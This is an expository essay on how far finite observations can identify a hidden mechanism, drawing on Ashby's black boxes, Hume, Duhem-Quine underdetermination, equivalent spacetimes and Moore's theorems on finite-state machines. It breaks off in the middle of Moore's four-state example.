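# Inferring a hidden mechanism from finite observations: what the data can and cannot settle

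## Black boxes, observations and mechanisms

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record but whose inside the observer cannot see. The problem of working out what such a box contains arose in electrical engineering. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave it a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In the original exercise, as he described it, an engineer receives a sealed box, applies any voltages he likes to its input terminals, reads the outputs, and has to deduce what he can about the contents. In one real case, a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, and somebody had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. Ashby thought the same problem turned up almost everywhere, for example when a clinician tests the speech of a patient with brain damage, or when a child works a door handle without seeing what connects it to the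 latch.

Physics may be in the same position. In *The Evolution of Physics*, Einstein and Infeld compared the physicist to a man with a watch he cannot open. He sees the hands move and hears the ticking. If he is ingenious, he can picture a mechanism that explains all of it, but he can never be sure that no other mechanism would do as well. The general question is when someone who cannot look inside may conclude that a model that fits every observation so far describes the actual mechanism.

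Ashby described the investigation of any system as a timed list of input settings and output readings, which he pictured as lever positions and dial readings. In his imaginary example, the system is a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing and the box hums steadily at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch over and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 he presses a button by accident and the box gets 20°C hotter. Once the inputs and outputs are chosen, everything anyone can learn from outside comes from rearranging such a list, "and nothing more". The experimenter must choose them because any real system has indefinitely many possible inputs, and a finite list will leave most of them out.

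### A box with three levers

A box has one lamp and three levers, A, B and C, each of which can be up or down, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings. In this simplified example, the lamp depends only on the levers' current positions, not on anything done earlier, and the same setting always gives the same result. An experimenter tests the box repeatedly but always leaves C down, so the record covers four settings. In those four, the lamp lights when A and B are in opposite positions and stays dark when they match.

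The box's behaviour is the complete rule that gives the lamp state for every setting, including settings nobody has tried. For a system with memory, the rule must link whole sequences of inputs to outputs. A model is any proposed account of the box's rule or of the parts inside it. A model fits the record if it gives the recorded lamp state for every trial. The tested range, which statisticians call the support of the data, is the set of inputs and conditions under which someone has observed the system. Here it is the four settings with C down.

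A rule for this box is a list of eight entries, one for each setting of the levers. Each entry is either lit or dark, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Each newly tried setting fixes one entry and halves the number of rules that fit the record, from 256 to 128, 64, 32 and then 16. Because C never moves, the other four settings remain untested, and all 2^4 = 16 ways of filling in their entries fit the record. Here are three of the sixteen.

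| A | B | C | Record | If C does nothing | If C reverses the lamp | If C cuts the lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | down | dark | dark | dark | dark |
| down | up | down | lit | lit | lit | lit |
| up | down | down | lit | lit | lit | lit |
| up | up | down | dark | dark | dark | dark |
| down | down | up | not tried | dark | lit | dark |
| down | up | up | not tried | lit | dark | dark |
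| up | down | up | not tried | lit | dark | dark |
| up | up | up | not tried | dark | lit | dark |

These are all ordinary rules. The middle one describes a stairwell light with three switches, where flipping any switch changes the lamp, and the last describes a master switch. Models like these are data-equivalent, meaning that they agree on every observation so far but may differ on others. Observationally equivalent models would agree on every possible observation of a stated kind. Counting the rules that fit the data doesn't help predict what happens when C goes up, because for any untried setting, eight of the sixteen rules have the lamp lit and eight have it dark.

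Repeating the same trials does not help identify the rule. Even if the experimenter goes through the four settings a million times, all sixteen rules give the same lamp state at every step, so no result can favour one over another. Repetition does give assurance that the lamp is steady at those four settings, which the example assumed. But a single trial with C up would eliminate eight of the rules.

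That remedy is not always available. In one of Ashby's worked records, a box with two input states and four output states runs for seventeen steps, filling seven of the eight cells in its table. The eighth stays blank because one output state appears only at the start, and the experimenter cannot bring it back by changing the inputs. Ashby also gives the more dramatic example of a new type of enemy mine that explodes while someone is studying it. Another mine of the same type would help, but there may not be one.

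With a fourth lever, D, also left down, there are 16 settings, 12 of them unseen, and 2^12 = 4,096 rules fit the observations. With a fifth idle lever, more than 268 million rules fit. The four observations are the same in every case, but each added lever is one more thing that could have been different while the experimenter was looking.

An "unseen lever" is an informal name for a variable that can change what the system does but kept one value throughout the observations, whether or not anyone knew of it. Ashby's nearest term is "parameter", a quantity whose value determines which of several ways a machine behaves, like a switch with three positions. C is an unseen lever only if it affects the lamp, and under the first of the three rules in the table it does not. So the experimenter cannot tell from the record whether C is an unseen lever, even though C itself is visible.

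A neglected variable is much easier to detect if it changes. In another of Ashby's examples, someone records the position of a 40 cm pendulum every quarter of a second. When the pendulum is released from 30°, the next readings are 10° and then 24° on the other side. When it is released from 10°, the next reading is 3°. The same position is followed by two different positions, so position alone cannot predict the next reading. Adding the pendulum's velocity to the list of variables removes the contradiction. A lever that stays down produces no such contradiction, so the record of the three-lever box would be equally consistent whether or not C mattered.

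Practical problems leave far more cases open. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos considers a rule with 100 two-valued inputs and a million examples. That leaves 2^100 − 10^6 cases open, roughly 10^30, and without further information no way of filling them in beats tossing a coin. Yet programs that learn rules from examples often do very well. Domingos's explanation is that the rules people want to learn are not drawn at random from all the mathematically possible ones. For example, similar cases tend to have similar outputs, and the dependence among variables tends to be limited.

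Assumptions of that kind can eliminate many rules. The record already establishes that A and B both affect the lamp, so if we assume that at most two levers do, C has no effect and only one of the sixteen rules remains. Whether that rule is correct depends entirely on the assumption, which no trial with C down could have tested.

### The rule and the parts that produce it

Suppose the experimenter finally raises C and finds the lamp dark at all four of the remaining settings, so C is a master switch. The table is now complete, and only one of the 256 possible rules fits it. This settles how the box behaves, at least if it has no memory, but not what is inside it.

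A mechanism is the parts inside a system and the way they act on one another to produce its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), philosophers of science have broadly adopted a similar minimal definition, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for some phenomenon. Some earlier definitions added requirements, such as that a mechanism work regularly or that one could in principle take each part out and study it elsewhere, but this report does not depend on them. One of the encyclopedia's diagrams shows the relation between inputs and outputs as the behaviour of the whole, and the mechanism as whatever comes between them.

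Two quite different wirings produce the master-switch rule. In both, C is an on-off switch in the live supply wire, closed when its lever is down. A and B are changeover switches, each of which connects one terminal to either of two others.

In the first wiring, current passes through A, along one of two wires to B, through B, and then through the lamp to the neutral return wire. The two wires cross over between A and B, so A and B select the same wire, and complete the circuit, exactly when their levers are in opposite positions.

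The second wiring puts the lamp between the two switches. Switch A connects one side of the lamp to the live wire when its lever is up and to the neutral wire when it is down, and switch B does the same for the other side. If the levers are in opposite positions, one side of the lamp is live and the other is neutral, so the lamp lights. If the levers are in the same position, both sides are at the same voltage and no current flows.

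These two boxes have identical eight-line tables, but they are not equally safe for someone changing the bulb. With A and B up and C down, the lamp is dark in both boxes, but in the second box both contacts of the lamp socket are live. The United States National Electrical Code has prohibited this arrangement, known as the Carter system, since 1923.

A voltmeter on the socket would distinguish the two boxes, but it would add an output that an experimenter with only levers and a lamp does not have. Ashby made the same point with a radio set. Its diagram of connections depends on whether someone tests it electrically or mechanically, because an insulator can hold two parts firmly together while passing no current between them. So any claim that outside observation cannot distinguish two mechanisms has to specify the inputs and outputs available to the observer.

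More than two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Ashby wrote that "the behaviour does not specify the connexions uniquely", and cited a result by the mathematician Claude Shannon on networks of relays, which are switches operated by an electric current. Shannon showed that an indefinitely large number of these networks can produce any given behaviour. As an example, Ashby drew three of the possible networks for a circuit that conducts only when two particular relays are both energised.

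Machines that behave identically can differ in materials as well as layout. In one of Ashby's examples, the first machine has an axle that turns a heavy wheel through a spring, while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. A dial shows how far the wheel has turned. The second machine feeds a voltage to a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in series, and a meter adds up the current that has passed. If the electrical values match the spring's stiffness, the wheel's inertia and the friction, and both machines start from rest, the same sequence of inputs, however long, gives the same sequence of outputs. With the middle of each machine covered, even infinitely many tests would not tell them apart. This is a harder case than the sixteen rules, where one more trial would have helped. As Ashby puts it, complete knowledge of the behaviour identifies the mechanism only "up to an isomorphism", meaning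 up to sameness of pattern.

People often guess correctly what is inside a device by using knowledge they bring from elsewhere. *Reasoning About Hidden Mechanisms* (Doyle, 1989) describes a computer program that proposes hidden mechanisms for mechanical, electrical and thermal devices, including a surprisingly puzzling test case, the pocket tyre gauge. To keep the number of hypotheses manageable, the method lists physical and causal constraints, ranks the types of causal structure a device might have, and controls the order in which the program generates hypotheses. Constraints like these come from general knowledge of devices, not from readings of the one gauge.

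### Hume's problem and this one

David Hume raised a broader doubt in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He asked what justifies people in expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish them because similar loaves have done so in the past. Logic alone cannot justify this expectation, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. One can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. An argument from experience would be circular, because every such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. Hume did not recommend giving up such expectations, which he attributed to custom or habit. Scholars still disagree about whether he thought this left them unjustified or only showed that reasoning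 is not their source.

To ask about the box, we can set Hume's doubt aside and assume that the lamp will keep behaving as it has at each of the four tested settings. All sixteen rules agree with that assumption. Hume's doubt applies equally to all of them and to both wirings, so resolving it would not help anyone choose among the rules or between the wirings. The remaining question is what follows about conditions nobody has tested and parts nobody has seen.

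The two problems overlap in one respect, because nobody repeats a trial exactly. Ashby said that a second experiment differs from the first only in some way that people agree to treat as negligible. So granting that a tested pattern continues means granting it for the conditions of the test, which include the positions of levers nobody knew about. If the box has a fourth lever on the back and somebody bumps it, the experimenter will think she is repeating an old trial when she is running a new one. Hume allowed for something like this when he wrote that new objects may be "only in appearance similar" to the ones already tried. His example was eggs, which look very much alike, though nobody expects them all to taste the same.

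## Rival theories that fit the same evidence

Underdetermination means that the evidence does not settle which of several incompatible models is true. It can affect whole scientific theories as well as the three-lever box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with an example in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She cannot have bought six oranges, but she could have bought, for example, one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

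Philosophers use "underdetermination" for two different problems. Holist underdetermination concerns which part of a theory to give up when one of its predictions fails. Contrastive underdetermination concerns how many theories a given body of evidence supports.

### Which assumption to blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the holist problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A hypothesis on its own implies almost nothing observable. To get a prediction from it, a physicist has to add assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other laws of nature. If the hypothesis H and the added assumptions A₁, A₂, … Aₙ together imply an observation that does not occur, then at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not determine which.

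Duhem's example was an experiment by Léon Foucault on the speed of light. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that it travels faster in air. Duhem pointed out that the failed prediction also rested on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, so the result did not by itself refute the particle hypothesis, though many believed it had. He thought physicists who cared enough could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result.

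Astronomers faced the same kind of choice twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, they kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit did not fit either, because its closest point to the Sun advances in a way the mechanics could not explain. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. This time the mechanics was wrong, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the advance.

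Probabilities offer one way to work out how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in each assumption behind it. Suppose that before observing the odd orbit, an astronomer gives Newton's mechanics a 95% probability and the seven-planet assumption a 60% probability, and treats the two as independent. (These figures are invented.) Suppose also that the odd orbit is impossible if both are true and equally likely in every other case. Observing it then rules out the 57% chance that both are true, leaving 43%. In 38 of those 43 points, the mechanics is right and the planet count is wrong. The probability of Newton's mechanics therefore falls only from 95% to 88%, while that of the seven-planet assumption falls from 60% to 7%.

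Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, uses this feature of probabilistic reasoning to argue against the idea that evidence bears only on whole theories. For example, helium's spectral lines in sunlight are strong evidence of helium in the Sun but hardly any for the optics of the camera, although the prediction depended on both. But how much blame each assumption receives depends on the priors. An astronomer who applied the same figures to Mercury would have blamed the wrong assumption.

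The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none can give up that belief, or she can decide that she is on another street, that she was wrong about what brick looks like, or that she is hallucinating. Quine thought she could keep any belief "come what may" if she changed enough of her other beliefs.

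Quine claimed that any belief can be kept whatever the evidence. Laudan replied in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that this is true but uninteresting if it means only that people are psychologically able to cling to any belief. If it means that clinging is always rational, Quine would have had to show that no rule of good reasoning ever forbids it, and he never surveyed those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Quine's behalf that the rules are themselves part of the web of belief, so appealing to them takes for granted something open to revision. This answer makes Quine hard to refute, but it doesn't show that every revision is equally reasonable.

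### Ties that end and ties that do not

A theory that has never failed a test may still have competitors. Duhem noted that when two theorems of geometry contradict each other, disproving one proves the other. But disproving that light is a stream of particles does not prove that it is a wave in a medium, because it might be neither. Eliminating one hypothesis establishes its competitor only if there are no other candidates, and an experiment that tests two hypotheses cannot rule out a third.

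Some ties between theories are temporary. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, gives the example of the particle and wave theories of light. Both could explain refraction, but the white spot experiment broke the tie by showing a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, as the wave theory predicts. A permanent tie would survive all possible evidence. The sixteen rules for the three-lever box are tied only until someone raises lever C. Ashby's two machines, one with a spring and a wheel and the other with an electrical circuit, cannot be told apart while their covers are on.

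In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, Worrall (2009) distinguishes data-equivalent theories, which agree on the data so far, from empirically equivalent theories, which share every consequence that can be stated in purely observational terms. Empirical equivalence is much harder to achieve because it also covers observations not yet made.

A data-equivalent rival costs almost nothing to make. Suppose that measurements at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give y = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The line y = x fits them, and so does

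y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all four points. At x = 5 the added term is c × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24c. With c = 1 the curve predicts 29 where the line predicts 5, and with c = −1 it predicts −19. The curves also part from the line between the measured points, by 0.5625c at x = 2.5. A fifth measurement of y = 5 at x = 5 would eliminate every value of c except zero. But multiplying the added term by (x − 5) produces a new family of curves that passes through all five points, and the same trick works after any finite number of measurements.

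Worrall accepts that one can always construct a data-equivalent rival to an accepted theory, and credits Duhem with showing this, but he denies that the evidence supports the rival equally well. The curve with c = 1 shows why one might agree with him, since the four measurements give no reason to choose 1 over any other number. Whether the line's simplicity is a reason to believe it is a separate question. One more measurement would test the curve. Rivals stay tied under every possible measurement only if they are observationally equivalent.

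### The argument from equivalent rivals

Such rivals matter most in the dispute over scientific realism. Realists hold that the best scientific theories are at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can observe. Anti-realists think that the success of a theory justifies less than that. One of their main arguments, as Tulodziecki sets it out, has two premises:

1. Every theory has rivals that are incompatible with it and observationally equivalent to it.
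2. Observationally equivalent theories are equally credible.

It follows that nobody is justified in believing any one theory. If two incompatible theories are equally probable, for instance, neither can have a probability above one half. The rivals must be incompatible, because otherwise they could all be true. The first premise must also cover every theory, since a few odd cases would cast doubt on only a few theories.

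Logic alone establishes a weaker claim than either premise. As Laudan puts it, for any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many incompatible theories imply that evidence. The polynomial curves are enough to prove this, but the claim applies only to finite data and leaves open how well the data support each theory.

The philosopher André Kukla proposed a way to construct an equivalent rival to any theory T. The rival, T′, is the claim that everything observable is just as T implies, but that T is false. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford objects that this raises the same doubt as Descartes's deceiving demon. It threatens belief in rocks and trees as much as belief in electrons, so it poses no special problem for science. Norton adds that working out what people will observe under T′ requires the machinery of T, which is not real according to T′. He compares T′ to a geology in which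 the world began in 4004 BC with its fossils already in the ground. The fossils are good evidence that the Earth is ancient, not that it began in 4004 BC. A more convincing case for the first premise would need examples of serious theories that have serious rivals.

### A universe at rest or in motion

The best-known example comes from Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space. Suppose instead that it drifts at a constant velocity v. A body at position x(t) in Newton's universe would be at x(t) + vt in this one.

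Adding the same constant velocity v to every body shifts all their positions by the same amount, vt, after time t, so the distances between them stay the same. Their accelerations also stay the same, because the second derivative of vt is zero. In Newton's theory, gravitational forces depend on masses and distances, and forces determine accelerations. So all the bodies, including the observers and their instruments, move relative to one another exactly as before. Each value of v gives a different theory, and no observation could favour one of them.

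This tie is provably permanent, but it matters little. The rivals agree about the laws of motion, gravity and the mass of every planet. They disagree only about v, which Newton's own theory implies nobody can measure. Kyle Stanford points out that a sensible Newtonian could drop the claim about v and keep the rest. Someone who wrongly believed that v was zero would still be right about nearly everything else. The example therefore shows that Newton's theory as he held it has infinitely many rivals, but it provides none for a version that takes no position on absolute rest.

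### Spacetimes that no observer could tell apart

General relativity provides another example, in which the rival theories differ over the shape of the entire universe. A spacetime is a model of a universe that includes all of its places and times. Because nothing travels faster than light, an observer can receive information only from her past light cone, the region from which a signal could have reached her by then. If that region is always a small part of the spacetime, very different spacetimes may fit what she sees.

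Norton (2009), in *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, imagines an ant that can survey only the 10,000 square feet around it. If the ant lives on an endless flat sheet of paper, it cannot rule out that the sheet is rolled into a cylinder a mile around. In 1977, David Malament gave an example from relativity, a universe with one dimension of space. Space there expands so fast that even an observer who lives forever sees only a strip 2π wide, in suitable units. No observer could ever find out whether space in their universe is an infinite line or a circle of circumference 2π.

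Malament defined a weak form of indistinguishability. A spacetime M is observationally indistinguishable from another, M′, if for every event in M there is an event in M′ whose past has exactly the same geometry. He suspected that almost every spacetime has a counterpart of this kind. Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved it and added a stronger condition. In words, the theorem is:

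> Let M be any spacetime that satisfies any set of local conditions and in which no event has the whole of spacetime in its past. Then M is observationally indistinguishable from some spacetime M′ that satisfies the same local conditions but has a different geometry.

A condition is local if it depends only on the geometry in the immediate neighbourhood of each point. Einstein's equations are local, so the theorem still holds if we assume that the laws found nearby apply everywhere. The spacetimes it excludes, which Manchak calls "causally bizarre", all permit a kind of time travel. The theorem also assumes the standard framework of general relativity, and that observers learn only about their own past light cones.

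Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, gives a plain version of the proof:

1. Choose a sequence of events p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, whose pasts together cover all of M. Then make infinitely many copies of M.
2. The past of p₁ is not the whole of M, so there is a region outside it. Cut a slit there in the first and second copies, and join the edges crosswise, so that anything entering one slit comes out of the other.
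3. Join the second copy to the third through slits that lie outside the past of p₂. Continue in the same way, using every even-numbered copy as a buffer, to form an endless chain.

The first copy contains the past of p₁ intact, the third contains the past of p₂, and so on. Every other event in M has a past that fits inside one of these, so everything that anyone in M could see also occurs somewhere in the chain. The chain is still a different universe, and someone in M can never rule out that she is in it. The relation holds in only one direction, because someone in the chain might see a join and realise that she is not in M.

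Manchak (2025) says that even the pooled data of all possible observers would not help. Norton (2003) wrote that the totality of their observations would settle the matter, though nobody could collect them in one place. The disagreement seems to depend on what the pooled data include. Each observer's past recurs somewhere in the chain, but pasts that overlap in M may lie in separate links. If the pooled records included which events the observers had in common, they could distinguish M from the chain.

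It is also disputed whether this is underdetermination of theory. Norton argued in 2009 that it is not, because M and M′ both obey general relativity and so are not competing theories. He classed it as a form of indeterminism, in which the theory and the observed part of the universe do not determine the rest. But this kind of case is more relevant to black boxes, because the two wirings of the master-switch box obey the same electrical laws and the experimenter wants to know which one is in the box.

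Norton also stressed that the theorem shows a failure of deduction, so inductive reasoning might still favour M. But he found it hard to justify inferring that there are no joins between universes from the fact that nobody has ever seen one. We can expect a radioactive atom to decay within ten half-lives because quantum theory gives the chance of this as 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. General relativity gives no chances for the various ways in which an observed region might continue, so the expectation that there are no joins has no such backing.

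Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!*, object to the chain itself. They argue that matching a reasonable spacetime point by point does not make the chain physically reasonable, and they propose a further condition that the chain fails. Manchak (2025) accepts that one might call the chain artificial, but its purpose is only to show that even all possible observations do not determine the universe's overall structure.

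Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, builds rivals from more familiar parts. He starts with standard models of an expanding universe that is filled with pressureless matter and begins at a singularity. He then combines Manchak's chain with a time-reversed version of a solution of Einstein's equations that astrophysicists use for collapsing stars. The resulting spacetime satisfies Einstein's equations and the usual conditions on energy, and some of its paths extend endlessly into the past, yet no observer in the original universe could tell the two apart. Linford concludes that induction from local laws cannot establish that all of spacetime had a beginning. His rivals still contain slits and joins, so anyone who can justify a rule about the universe as a whole could still raise the kind of objection Fano and Cinti make.

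### Whether equivalent rivals are equally credible

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises of the anti-realist argument in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). They disputed the claim that every theory has equivalent rivals, arguing that a judgment that two theories are equivalent is never final. New instruments change what people can observe, as a voltmeter would for the two wirings of the lamp, and scientists also change the auxiliary assumptions they use to derive predictions.

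Defenders of the argument can reply that we should compare complete systems of belief, including their auxiliary assumptions. They can also reply that a theory is underdetermined if it always has some equivalent rival, even if the rival keeps changing. This second reply requires new rivals to keep appearing, and a few examples cannot guarantee that they will. Better instruments, however, would not remove the limit in Manchak's theorem, because the speed of light restricts what its observers can see.

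Laudan and Leplin argued that two theories with the same observable consequences need not be equally well supported, because a theory's observable consequences are not the same thing as the evidence for it. The hypothesis that regular reading of scripture brings on puberty in boys implies that a boy who reads scripture will reach puberty. He does, but this doesn't support the hypothesis, because he would have reached it anyway. Conversely, one black crow is some evidence that the next will be black, though neither fact implies the other. A theory can also gain support by following from a more general theory that has succeeded elsewhere.

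John Earman replied in *Underdetermination, Realism, and Reason* (1993) that nobody can judge how serious the problem is without specifying a method of inductive reasoning. He chose the Bayesian method, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E, Bayes's theorem gives

P(T₁|E) / P(T₂|E) = [P(E|T₁) / P(E|T₂)] × [P(T₁) / P(T₂)]

The left side is the odds between the theories after the evidence, and the last fraction is the odds before it. If both theories give the same probability to every possible observation, the middle fraction always equals 1, so someone who starts at odds of 9 to 1 will still be at 9 to 1 after a million experiments.

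On this account equivalent theories need not be equally credible, so the second premise is false as it stands. But any difference in their credibility comes entirely from the priors, a consequence that Norton accepts even though he rejects the underdetermination argument. Laudan and Leplin's indirect evidence can change the odds only if the two theories, together with background knowledge, give different probabilities to some observation. Theories can do this even when they logically imply the same observations. If the probabilities are all the same, a realist needs some other reason to favour one theory, usually simplicity or explanatory power, and philosophers disagree about whether those are signs of truth.

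### One theory in two notations

Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics would produce sentences that contradict the textbooks, but the theory would be the same. Norton (2003) suspects that the famous examples of equivalent rivals are often also one theory in different words. Proving in a few pages that two theories agree on everything observable requires a manageable description of each theory's observable consequences. That description will normally use the theory's central concepts, because the theory would not need them if its consequences could be described without them. So a short proof has to work by matching the concepts of one theory with those of the other.

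If every part of one theory matches a part of the other, the two are probably the same theory in different notations. Norton's example is matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two versions of quantum theory from the 1920s. If one theory has a part with no match in the other, that part is probably surplus, since the other theory fits the same observations without it. Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electromagnetism included an ether with a true state of rest, while Einstein's special relativity predicted the same observations without one. Most physicists discarded the state of rest. Norton claims only that provably equivalent theories are strong candidates for being one theory, but this is enough to make them poor evidence that every theory has genuine rivals.

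Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, warn that parts of a theory that seem surplus can turn out to matter. They imagine adding an undetectable dragon in a garage to particle physics. The dragon looks like a perfect example of something to discard, until scientists a century later invent a dragon detector. A more realistic example is David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which requires the absolute velocities that Einstein removed from physics. If physicists came to accept Bohm's version, they would have a reason to bring absolute velocities back. Frost-Arnold and Magnus conclude that no rule settles when to treat two theories as one, because it depends on whether there are good reasons, in the particular case, to believe in fewer things.

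Ashby's two machines show another limit of Norton's argument. Both obey an equation of the form ax″ + bx′ + kx = input, where x is the reading on the dial and the marks indicate its first and second rates of change. This equation is enough to prove them equivalent, and they do share a structure, but opening them shows that their parts are different. When the question is which parts are inside a box, a short proof of equivalence does not show that two answers are the same. Norton's argument is more persuasive about absolute rest, where there is nothing to open and inspect. Norton himself was unsure how to apply it to the indistinguishable spacetimes, which he set aside as highly contrived.

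### Asking to see the rival

Many philosophers do not think the mere possibility of an equivalent rival is a reason to doubt a theory. Philip Kitcher's response was "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious" to shake confidence in the theory. On this view, scientists may go on believing their theory until someone produces a rival.

Earman offered two examples of rival theories that he thought no observation could distinguish. One is a version of Newton's theory of gravity in which curved spacetime replaces the gravitational field, and the other involves spacetimes that observers cannot tell apart. He suggested that a few real examples should make people worry that "only a lack of imagination" hides many more, though he admitted that he had not shown how far the problem extends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers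 of science reply that the convincing examples all come from one highly mathematical part of physics and don't show that geology or medicine has the same problem. Norton would add that the curved version of Newton's theory may just be the old one with some surplus structure removed. Kyle Stanford has a different worry, which doesn't depend on such rivals. He argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported equally well.

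Linford sees a risk in judging rivals one at a time. In 2012 the physicists Audrey Mithani and Alexander Vilenkin examined three models of a universe without a beginning, found that none of them could be eternal in the past, and concluded that the universe probably had a beginning. Linford objects that many small probabilities can add up to a large one. If there were 200 mutually exclusive models of that kind, each with a probability of 0.4%, it would be reasonable to dismiss any one of them, but the chance that one of the 200 was true would be 80%. Models nobody has thought of would add to the total. This example does not show that the actual total is large, and Linford notes that nobody has a good way to assign probabilities over all possible cosmological models. But it does mean that the absence of any single serious rival supports a theory less than Kitcher's challenge suggests.

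### What constructive empiricism infers

Van Fraassen's own position, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable phenomena are all true. Accepting a theory then requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. Observationally equivalent rivals do not undermine that belief, because if one of them is adequate, they all are.

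Van Fraassen argues for this position on the grounds that belief in empirical adequacy is the least anyone needs to take full advantage of a theory, and that believing more adds risk. Readers often think he infers it from the existence of equivalent rivals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a mistake. He only declines to affirm that the unobservable parts of a theory are real, whereas under Kukla's T′ they do not exist. For the master-switch box, a constructive empiricist who could observe only the levers and the lamp would believe the eight-line table and take no position on the wiring.

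Critics reply that if caution is the goal, van Fraassen should be even more cautious, because empirical adequacy goes far beyond the data. It covers every observable event, including future events and those nobody will ever witness. The line y = x and the curve with c = 1 agree on all four measurements, but at most one of them can be right at x = 5. Van Fraassen accepts that risk because he thinks a smaller one would not be enough. He rejects the argument that, having taken it, "one might as well hang for a sheep as a lamb" and believe the whole theory. Most philosophers of science see no reason to limit belief to this minimum and would believe as much as the evidence supports.

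## Why no finite experiment identifies an unknown machine

An experimenter who can move all three levers of the lamp box can complete its table in eight trials, provided the lamp responds only to the current setting. Many devices also respond to earlier inputs. For example, pushing the bar of a turnstile opens it only after someone has inserted a coin. A full description of such a device must cover its response to every sequence of inputs. Any sequence can be made one input longer, so there are infinitely many and nobody can try them all.

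In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked how much one can learn about a machine from outside. He studied finite-state machines, which have a finite number of states, inputs and outputs. At each step, the current state determines the output, and the current state and input together determine the next state. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push on the unlocked bar locks it again. Many later authors also let the output depend on the input, but this does not affect the arguments below.

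In what Moore called a simple experiment, the experimenter feeds inputs one at a time to a single copy of the machine, choosing each input based on the outputs so far. In a multiple experiment, she has several copies that all start in the same state, or one copy that she can reset between runs. Two machines, each with a given starting state, are distinguishable if some sequence of inputs would make their outputs differ, even if nobody has tried that sequence.

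### A rival with a counter

Moore's second theorem is that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine, distinguishable from the first, that would have given the same results. The proof shows how to build this other machine. Let the original machine S have n states, and let the experiment have length k, meaning the experimenter reads at most k outputs in any run.

1. Make k + 1 copies of S and number them from 0 to k. Each state of the rival T is a pair (q, j), where q is a state of S and j is the number of the copy. T therefore has n(k + 1) states.
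2. Start T in copy 0, in the state that matches the starting state of S. Whenever an input would take S from q to q′, let it take T from (q, j) to (q′, j + 1). On reaching copy k, T stays there and only q changes.
3. In copies 0 to k − 1, give (q, j) the same output that q has in S. In copy k, give it a different output.

While the experimenter reads her k outputs, T passes through copies 0 to k − 1, always in the state that matches that of S, so the two machines' outputs agree. The next output would come from copy k and would differ. This holds whatever inputs she chose, and also for a multiple experiment, because no single run is longer than k.

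Suppose S has one state and always outputs 0, and the experiment has length 10. T has 1 × 11 = 11 states in a row. The first ten output 0, and the eleventh outputs 1 forever, so the experiment can't distinguish T from S. An eleventh reading would distinguish them, but a 12-state machine built the same way would output 0 for all eleven readings. The curves in the previous section worked in the same way.

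A rival that matches a million readings needs 1,000,001 states. Twenty on-off switches are enough to provide that many, because n switches have 2^n combined positions. T follows one fixed table throughout, so it doesn't require the kind of change in the laws of nature that Hume worried about. The experimenter stops before reaching the part of the table where the two machines differ.

Moore concluded that no experiment can pick out a completely unknown machine from the class of all finite-state machines. An experiment may still identify the machine if the experimenter has some reason to think it belongs to a smaller class.

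His first theorem concerns a different difficulty. Here the experimenter knows the machine's whole table and wants to know only which state it started in. Moore gave an example with four states:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

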